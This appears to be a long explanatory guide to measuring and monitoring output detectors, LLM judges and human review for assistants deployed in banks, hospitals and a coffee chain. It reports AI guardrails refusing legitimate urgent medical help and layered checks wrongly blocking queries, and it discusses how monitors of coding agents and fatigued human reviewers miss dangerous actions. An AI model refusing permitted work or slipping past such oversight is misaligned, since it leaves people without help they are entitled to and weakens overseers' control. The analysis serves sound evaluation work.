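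A second model from another company can still make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

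Shared misses matter most when a bank runs two detectors and flags anything that either one finds. If each has 90% recall and their misses are independent, together they miss about 5 of the 500 violations. If they miss the same ones, they miss 50, as many as one detector would alone.

Giving the second check different evidence is a more promising way to avoid shared errors. If a response promises loan approval, for example, the second check could look up whether the lender has approved the loan. *Exstill* describes a Google system in which a probe of the model's internal activity passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination is more accurate than Flash alone and costs about a fiftieth as much. Anthropic's second stage did well using the same model and evidence as the first, probably because many of the first stage's false alarms came from deliberate caution.

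### When any check can block

A bank that screens for several kinds of failure may let each detector block an answer on its own. With five independent detectors that each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable answers, the share stopped is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

That is about 9,600 acceptable answers a day. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 2%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.4%. The combined rate is lower if the detectors tend to wrongly flag the same answers.

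*CivicShield* (2026) estimates that seven layers of checks in a government chatbot would wrongly refuse 7.8% of queries, and calls this unacceptable for a public service. It proposes adding each flag to a risk score and blocking a query only when the total is high, which brings the modelled rate below 3%.

Requiring two of the bank's five detectors to agree would cut false alarms to about 0.4%, but this makes sense only if the detectors look for the same failure. If each looked for a different one, an answer containing Daniel Webb's income would set off only the privacy detector and go through.

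False alarms can also accumulate inside a single tool. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark for tools that look for invented references in academic papers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could search several databases, its false-positive rate rose about 3.4-fold, to 43%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks some real papers. A staged version, in which ordinary software checked the references first and passed only the unresolved ones to the model, had a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. The researchers developed that software alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

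### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The bank can choose a threshold by comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose an answer has probability p of being a violation, a false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the answer is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is a violation, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

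(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN)

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs.

If a false alarm costs $2 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $500, the threshold is 2 / 502, or about 0.4%. The bank should flag an answer even when it is almost certainly acceptable. With these costs, the detector with 18% precision is a bargain:

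| | False alarms | Misses | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 500 | $250,000 |
| First check alone | 1,990 | 50 | $28,980 |
| Both checks | 199 | 72.5 | $36,648 |

The second check improves precision but costs the bank over $7,600 a day. It saves money only if a false alarm costs more than about $6.30.

The low threshold makes sense when a flag only sends the answer to a reviewer, but blocking an answer can also cause harm. Suppose a patient tells a hospital's assistant that her lips are swelling after a new antibiotic, and the assistant correctly tells her to call an ambulance. A detector for unauthorised medical advice might block that reply. If the hospital values the harm of withholding urgent advice at $4,500 and still values the harm of a miss at $500, the threshold for blocking is 4,500 / 5,000, or 90%.

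If only 1% of acceptable replies are urgent and the rest cost $2 to block, the average false alarm costs about $47 and the threshold is about 9%. Using that threshold for every message would let through too many routine violations and block too much urgent advice, so the hospital should identify urgent messages first and treat them separately. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where the cost of approving a fraud depends on the size of the transaction. A hospital doesn't have to use dollar amounts and might prefer to rank outcomes by severity.

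Refusing can also leave a patient without help that the assistant could have given safely. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four guardrail models on high-risk medical questions. The guardrails prevented some unsafe answers, but often replaced them with generic refusals when the user needed safe advice or a referral. When a guardrail blocks an answer, the patient should at least see an emergency number.

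### Making scores mean what they say

The cost rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that an answer scored 0.2 has a 20% chance of being a violation. To check this, the bank can have people label answers with scores near 0.2, see whether about one in five is a violation, and repeat this for other scores.

Raw scores are often too extreme. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on content moderation and found all six overconfident. Temperature scaling is a simple correction that converts each score to log-odds, divides by a number T, and converts the result back to a score. For example, a score of 0.95 has log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94. Dividing by T = 3 gives 0.98, which converts back to a score of about 0.73. A hospital that blocked replies at 0.90 would have blocked this one before the correction but not after it. Hu fitted T separately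 for each model, and the best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Calibration doesn't make a detector better at distinguishing violations from acceptable answers. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can't help if the violations have low scores. Among the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of harmful items.

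Scores calibrated on a test set can also be wrong in live use, because test sets usually contain far more violations. About half of Hu's items were harmful. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate. For a detector calibrated on a balanced test set, it simplifies to:

p′ = b × p / (b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p))

Here p is the original score and b is the base rate in live use. At the bank, b is 0.005, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0995), or about 4%. That is high enough to justify a $2 review but far too low to justify blocking urgent advice. The formula assumes that the share of violations has changed but that violations and acceptable answers still look the same. It also needs an estimate of b, which the bank can get by labelling a random sample of its answers.

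### When reviewers get tired

The cost calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every real violation among the flags. At two minutes each, reviewing 2,440 flags a day would take about 81 hours, which is the work of roughly ten full-time reviewers.

People who see many harmless warnings can stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

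Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. A bank's reviewers, whose job is to read flags, would probably do better. But confidence doesn't reliably show that someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident when they missed hidden defects.

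Hospitals have dealt with alert fatigue for years. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts, and that habitual overriding can make them miss important ones. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an overridden alert may have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have had a good reason to ignore it, so an override isn't proof of fatigue.

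Reviewer fatigue can reverse the earlier conclusion about the bank's second check. Suppose reviewers who read all 2,440 flags a day recognise 80% of the real violations, and so stop 360. With the second check, they would read only 627 flags, 428 of them real, and would stop more than 360 violations if they recognised at least 85% of those. A modest improvement in attention would therefore make up for the violations that the second check discards. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds that sending every risky action to a reviewer who tires can be less safe than sending fewer.

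A company can also make false alarms less disruptive by giving the agent feedback and letting it try again. With Anthropic's check, a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Different thresholds for different failures

No single threshold suits all four failures, because the costs differ and so does what the company can do with a flag.

Software can replace a compliance violation such as "your approval is guaranteed" with "you may qualify". This does the customer almost no harm, so the threshold can be low. For vaguer rules, scores in a range around the threshold need to go to a person or a slower model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) recommends choosing that range separately for each kind of failure. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, a margin of 0.05 on either side sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 for review, while a margin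 of 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30, which could be most of the traffic.

For sensitive data, the threshold should depend on the recipient. Nobody can undo a disclosure to a stranger, so even a small risk justifies holding the message. Anthropic goes further and designs its check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. But hiding a patient's allergy from her own doctor could be more dangerous than showing it, so a hospital shouldn't apply the threshold it uses for strangers to the staff treating her.

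A suspected hallucination can trigger a search of the product list or a case database. A search uses few resources, so its threshold can be much lower than the threshold for withholding the answer.

For unequal treatment, the threshold applies to a paired test instead of a single reply. The company must decide how large a gap, and how much evidence for it, should trigger an investigation. A missed bias can affect every similar customer until someone finds it, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing. So it makes sense to investigate on weaker evidence than the usual 5% significance level, and to require stronger evidence before concluding that the assistant discriminates.

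## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

The bank's threshold calculation uses a recall, a false-positive rate and a base rate. A company first estimates these by testing before release, then has to keep checking them because its customers, documents and models change.

### Building a test set

The mortgage broker's best source of test questions is his customers' past emails. He could pick 500 questions from them at random, remove the personal details and run them through the whole system, including its documents and tools. A random sample shows how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, but it contains few serious cases. If 1% of replies break a rule, he can expect about five violations in 500, which is too few to measure a detector's recall.

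He therefore needs a second set, made up of rare but serious cases, such as a customer who has just missed a payment or one who asks about another client's loan. He should report results for the two sets separately, because precision measured on a set with many violations will be much higher than precision in use.

People who know the rules should label the replies without seeing the detector's verdict. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that annotators who see a model's verdict tend to approve it. The paper also found that any test of written answers has limited coverage, since an answer's text could violate only 155 of the 745 clauses examined in professional codes of ethics, or about one in five.

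The set also needs harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score. For example, a request for advice on showing only a fund's profitable years should be paired with a request for advice on presenting its full record clearly.

### Trident-Bench and newer tests

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Trident-Bench, which tests whether models go along with unethical requests in three regulated fields. The benchmark has 2,652 prompts, of which 911 concern finance, 887 law and 854 medicine. Each violates a principle from a professional code, such as the American Bar Association's rules. Three annotators reviewed every prompt, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

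The study ran 19 models three times on each prompt, except that specialist models were tested only in their own fields. Two LLM judges scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, and Llama Guard 4, a safety model, came close to GPT-4o. Several models built for law or finance did worst. One finance model, when asked about showing only the profitable years, replied that some advisers highlight strong quarters.

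The result is a reason not to assume that a specialist model has learned its profession's ethics, but it dates from July 2025 and the models are old. The annotators had relevant coursework and had passed an ethics quiz, but didn't need a professional licence. Keeping only unanimous cases also removed the borderline requests that a compliance officer would most want to test.

Newer models' overall safety scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Many models scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries, one of the two weakest categories. The benchmark gives full marks for refusing, so a score of 1.00 doesn't show that a model would help with a legitimate request.

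TenetBench, published in October 2026, contains 3,433 requests that conflict with 15 Russian-language professional codes and pairs them with legitimate requests set in the same situations. Anichkov and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode, and 11 of them produced conflicting text for most of the improper requests. Nearly three-quarters of the models' warnings accompanied the improper text, so a detector that treats a warning as a sign of safety would be wrong most of the time. The models that more often complied with the codes did so by declining the improper requests, and they still helped with the legitimate ones.

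### One correct answer and sixteen

A customer who asks the same question twice should get the same correct advice. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that companies treat inconsistency in a commercial chatbot's answers as a compliance failure in its own right. Most test scores are based on a single attempt at each question, so they don't show whether the answers are consistent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference on 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

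The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on all 16 (63.0% against 92.4%).

If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question exposes the intermittent errors. Rewording it helps with the consistent ones, because a model that failed one question in a group usually got the other three right every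 time.

These percentages don't predict a mortgage assistant's error rate, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved misreading an image. On text alone, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the stricter measure, so the risk of error is greater for an assistant that reads scanned payslips than for one that reads typed questions.

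Models score much lower on harder professional tasks. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulation of emergency medicine, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24.8% of tasks on one try and 13.8% on all three tries. GPT-5.4 passed 12.6% and 3.1%, respectively. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that tested each task once would still overestimate how many the assistant could handle reliably.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from its choice of words, doesn't eliminate failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model still failed on about 5.5% of runs at that setting.

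### What an automated judge needs to know

Companies usually use an LLM judge to score large test sets, but the correct verdict can depend on facts the judge wasn't given. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of a question about getting in shape for a big event. A model suggested eating a little less and exercising more, which is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

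The researchers collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without knowing who had asked and once with a profile of the user. The table shows the range of average scores across the three models:

| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
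| User with low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| User with medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| User with high vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

Without a user profile, the judge in effect rated the advice for an average person. Its ratings slightly underestimated how safe the advice was for the least vulnerable users and greatly overestimated how safe it was for the most vulnerable.

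The researchers then included as many as five facts about the user in the question itself, so that the assistant could adapt its advice. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

No doctors or financial advisers checked the ratings, so the exact gap is uncertain. A judge might also mark an answer down simply because the profile describes someone in difficulty. It still seems right that each test case should include a customer profile and that the judge should see it. When the assistant couldn't have known a fact that the right answer depended on, the label should record whether the assistant should have asked for it.

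A judge can also reach its verdict without using the rule it receives. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then removed or altered the rule. Deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts, swapping it for an unrelated one changed 8.2%, and changing "must" to "must not" changed 7.0%. The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate with the rule and stayed within four percentage points of that without it.

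The likely reason is that many of the cases, which came from *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), were easy. A model can recognise an obvious breach of a data protection law without reading the law, but it can't infer that a broker recently changed his fee policy. The paper's very high scores on four EU financial regulations are therefore weak evidence that a model can apply a new rule.

The broker can run the same test on his own judge by deleting a rule and seeing which verdicts change. Judges can pass this test. When Anichkov and colleagues replaced the relevant clause with one from another profession's code, 91.3% of their judge's violation verdicts changed to "no violation".

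### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes every test. If it fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at the bank |
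|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | About 11,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

A system that failed 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time, so 300 clean tests can't rule out a 1% failure rate. If one of the 300 tests fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Published evaluations can be much smaller than this. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used 25 prompts for each of ten policies, including one on unqualified medical, legal and financial advice. A model that passed all 25 could still fail on about one in nine similar prompts.

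The limit has long been known in statistics. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites versions of it from 1934 and 1983, and a 1993 paper on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure rate. A company may want more than 95% confidence when failures are serious. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) models a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator would need at least 915 clean tests for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

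The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 results but much less information than asking 300 different questions, because repeating a question the model always gets right adds little.

Concentrating on dangerous cases reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose 1% of a hospital assistant's messages are urgent, and it handles 300 different urgent test messages without a failure. The upper limit on these failures is then 1% of urgent messages, or 0.01% of all messages. Establishing the same limit from a random sample of all messages would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

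The company also has to define what counts as a failure before it measures the failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore changes how the two models compare, and how many failures the company should expect when it multiplies the failure rate by its traffic.

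### Running beside staff

Before customers see the assistant's replies, the broker can let it draft answers to real messages while his staff continue to send their own. Someone then labels both answers without knowing which one the assistant wrote. The staff's answer isn't always right, so a difference between the two shouldn't automatically count as the assistant's mistake.

This kind of trial works well for first replies but poorly for long conversations. The customer's second message responds to what the staff member wrote, so nobody learns how the customer would have responded to the assistant. Finding problems in later replies requires simulated conversations, followed by a small release in which staff read every exchange.

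Long conversations can contain serious faults that automated checks miss. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used conversations generated by test software to study an assistant that takes orders for a coffee chain in Singapore. Across 100 conversations, the automated gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In one kind of test, the customer asks what is in her cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. To judge the reply, a detector has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart.

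The LLM judge had detected many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the order confirmation, but the scoring form had no category for either, so the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores and reported a failure only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

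A better judge would not have fixed this. The broker can check for the same fault by feeding known violations through his live system and confirming that each one raises an alert, reaches a person and appears in the monthly count.

### Sampling what the detector did not flag

Once the assistant is live, reviewing only the flagged answers can show a detector's precision but not its recall. The bank's detector flags 2,440 of 100,000 answers a day, and 450 of those flagged are real violations. To look for violations the detector missed, the bank has to label a random sample of the other 97,560 answers.

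Suppose reviewers read 1,000 unflagged answers and find no violations. The upper limit on the violation rate among unflagged answers is then 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, which would be about 293 missed violations a day. Recall could be as low as 450 / (450 + 293), or 61%. The bank needs to keep sampling for weeks before it can say with much confidence that recall is near 90%.

The bank can also estimate its true violation rate from the share of answers the detector flags. If θ is the true rate and q is the flag rate, real violations contribute recall × θ to the flags. Acceptable answers contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ), where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Adding the two and solving for θ gives:

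θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the bank, q is 2.44%, recall is 90% and specificity is 98%:

θ = (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.5%

The raw flag rate is almost five times the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from estimating recall and specificity with human labels. The labelled examples don't need the same share of violations as live traffic, so the bank can collect extra violations to measure recall.

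When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity is 97.8% instead of 98%, the estimated violation rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.27%, and at 97.5% it is negative. If the bank estimated specificity from 1,000 acceptable answers, the 95% interval for its violation rate would run from zero to about 1.5%. Having people read 1,000 random answers would be more precise, since five violations in 1,000 give an interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. The correction is more useful for common faults. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, which is precise enough for a failure rate of 40% but not for one of 0.5%.

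A weak judge also makes the estimate unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this happens when recall and specificity add up to little more than one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the detector flags nothing, as happened with the coffee chain's gate, the formula can't recover the true rate.

The correction also assumes that recall and specificity stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. A bank's products and customers can change over a year, so it should label a new sample about once a month to measure the rates again.

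### Drift and retesting

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's inputs or behaviour. The simplest way to detect it is to set an alert for when the daily number of flags falls outside set limits. If the bank's answers were independent, the count without drift would be between about 2,290 and 2,590 on nearly every day. Real counts vary more because customers ask about the same things at the same time, so the bank should base its limits on several weeks of its own records.

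A fall in flags deserves as much attention as a rise. If recall dropped from 90% to 50%, the detector would raise about 200 fewer flags a day, and the bank's dashboard would make it look as if violations had fallen. Running a fixed set of known violations through the detector every day would reveal the drop in recall. The bank can also watch for changes in the mix of languages and topics, since a detector can get worse when customers start asking about something new.

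Some changes come from the supplier. While preparing their evaluation, Kelly and colleagues found that Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested 3.5 could have ended up using 3.6 without changing its own software.

Reasoning settings can also change test results. Reducing the reasoning effort from its highest setting to low lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the 16-answer measure by at least 18 points but made no clear difference to Gemini 4 Neon's. In TenetBench, turning reasoning on halved the number of refusals from two models. A company that changes this setting to save money should treat it as a change to the system and repeat its tests.

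The same applies to changes in the prompt, the documents, the tools or the judge. Anichkov and colleagues cite a study in which three identical runs of one judge disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs. Moving a policy's exceptions to the top, without changing their content, reversed up to a further 9.1%. The company should run the old and new versions several times on the same cases to separate a real change from this noise.

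In the coffee chain's third round of human review, several of the newly found problems were ones that developers had fixed earlier, and the gate missed them again. Every fixed failure should therefore become a permanent test case. The company should also keep some test cases hidden from its developers, because a team that keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 500 questions may do little to improve answers to other questions.

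### Logs, privacy and incident records

An auditor who asks why a customer received a particular reply in March needs to reconstruct the system as it was in March:

| Auditor's question | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| What did the customer see? | The message, the model's draft and the final reply |
| What was the reply based on? | The retrieved documents, their versions and any tool results |
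| Which system wrote it? | Versions of the model, prompt, settings and detectors |
| Why did it go out? | Each detector's result, the policy and threshold in force, and any check that didn't run |
| Who approved it? | The reviewer, the time, what the reviewer saw and the decision |

Teams can easily forget to record when a check didn't run. Without that record, a reply that passed every detector looks the same as one sent while the detectors were down.

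A complete log is also one of the most sensitive files the company holds. Giving judges a profile of each customer, as the user-context study suggests, adds more sensitive data. Redacting everything reduces the risk but can destroy the evidence. If the log replaces Daniel Webb's income with "[REDACTED]", the broker can't prove which figure the assistant disclosed or whether it was accurate.

One compromise is to keep two records. The everyday log holds versions, scores, decisions and a code for each customer, which is enough to monitor drift. The full text goes into a separate store that few people can open, which logs each access and deletes the text sooner where the law permits. The everyday log can also keep a hash of the full text, a short string computed from it that will no longer match if anyone alters the original. Hashing a single income does little to hide it, because anyone with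 the log could hash every plausible salary and look for a match.

Incident records let the company learn from individual failures. If a customer complains about the Hearthside Loan, the broker should search the log for every other reply that mentions it, contact the customers who received those replies, and record the cause, the fix and the new test case. He should also record near misses, such as an invented programme that staff noticed before the reply went out. The number of recorded incidents depends on how hard the company looks, so a rise after it starts random sampling may mean that detection has improved.

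### Whether screening reduces failures in live use

Detection scores and false-alarm rates don't directly measure whether fewer customers receive bad answers. PGuard's figures from real traffic cover only false alarms, Anthropic's figures for its coding agent cover false alarms and misses, and SIRIN's gain in accuracy came from test questions. None of these results compares how many failures reached users of a live service with and without screening. The results make it likely that screening reduces these failures, but they are weak evidence of how much.

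Comparing the months before and after a safeguard's launch would not be convincing evidence that it works, because models improve over the same period. Charlotin attributes most of the 2026 decline in court filings containing AI hallucinations to better models and tools. A law firm that had installed a citation checker in April might have attributed its entire drop in hallucinated citations to the checker.

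It would be better for the bank to add a new detector to a randomly chosen half of its conversations, keep its existing checks on all of them, and have people label a random sample of the answers customers received in each half. If the detector cut violations from 0.5% to 0.05%, about 2,500 labelled answers from each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Because a bank can reduce bad answers just by giving fewer answers, the reviewers should also count the correct answers that the detector blocked and the customers who gave up waiting.
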